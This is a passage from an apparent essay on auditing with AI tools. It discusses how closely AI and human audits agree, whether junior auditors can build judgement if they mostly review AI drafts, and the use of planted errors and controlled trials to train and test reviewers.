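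Human checkers make mistakes too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86 per cent of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. An audit firm should therefore have someone else settle any differences between the original output and the re-performed work.

### Can juniors learn to review work they never prepare?

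Most of these measures depend on competent reviewers, who have traditionally learned by preparing workpapers themselves. The FRC mentions that human knowledge and expertise may erode over time, but it treats this as a risk to the organisation and leaves it out of its guidance, which covers risks to the quality of individual audits. The two kinds of risk are hard to separate, because a firm whose seniors never learned to recognise a suspicious contract will eventually do worse audits.

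Some evidence supports the concern. Holmstrom and Peters cite research showing that auditors develop judgement on the job, starting with the early-career tasks that are easiest to automate. In Carrasco's experiment, students who had just prepared similar work caught more mechanical errors. In the data on accounting software, experienced accountants also made better use of the system's warnings than junior accountants did, although their experience may not have been the reason.

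The online workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most of the altered digits after only a few screens of instructions and two examples. People can evidently learn to check a figure against its source without first spending years preparing such work. The workers did much worse when they had to apply the reporting rules, which is closer to what a senior auditor does.

Juniors may be able to learn those rules in other ways. Holmstrom and Peters allow that auditors could learn the fundamentals through training or from other people's experience. A junior who reviews AI drafts may also see far more contracts than one who prepares each workpaper by hand, and could learn a lot from them with good feedback. But ordinary review often doesn't provide that feedback, since nobody tells the junior about errors that everyone missed.

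Planted errors could provide that feedback. Firms could also have juniors prepare some work without AI before they review AI drafts of the same kind, and compare their results with an experienced auditor's. This would use some of the time the tools save. To find out whether it is worthwhile, a firm could randomly assign new staff to offices with different amounts of manual preparation, then give everyone the same planted-error test after two years.
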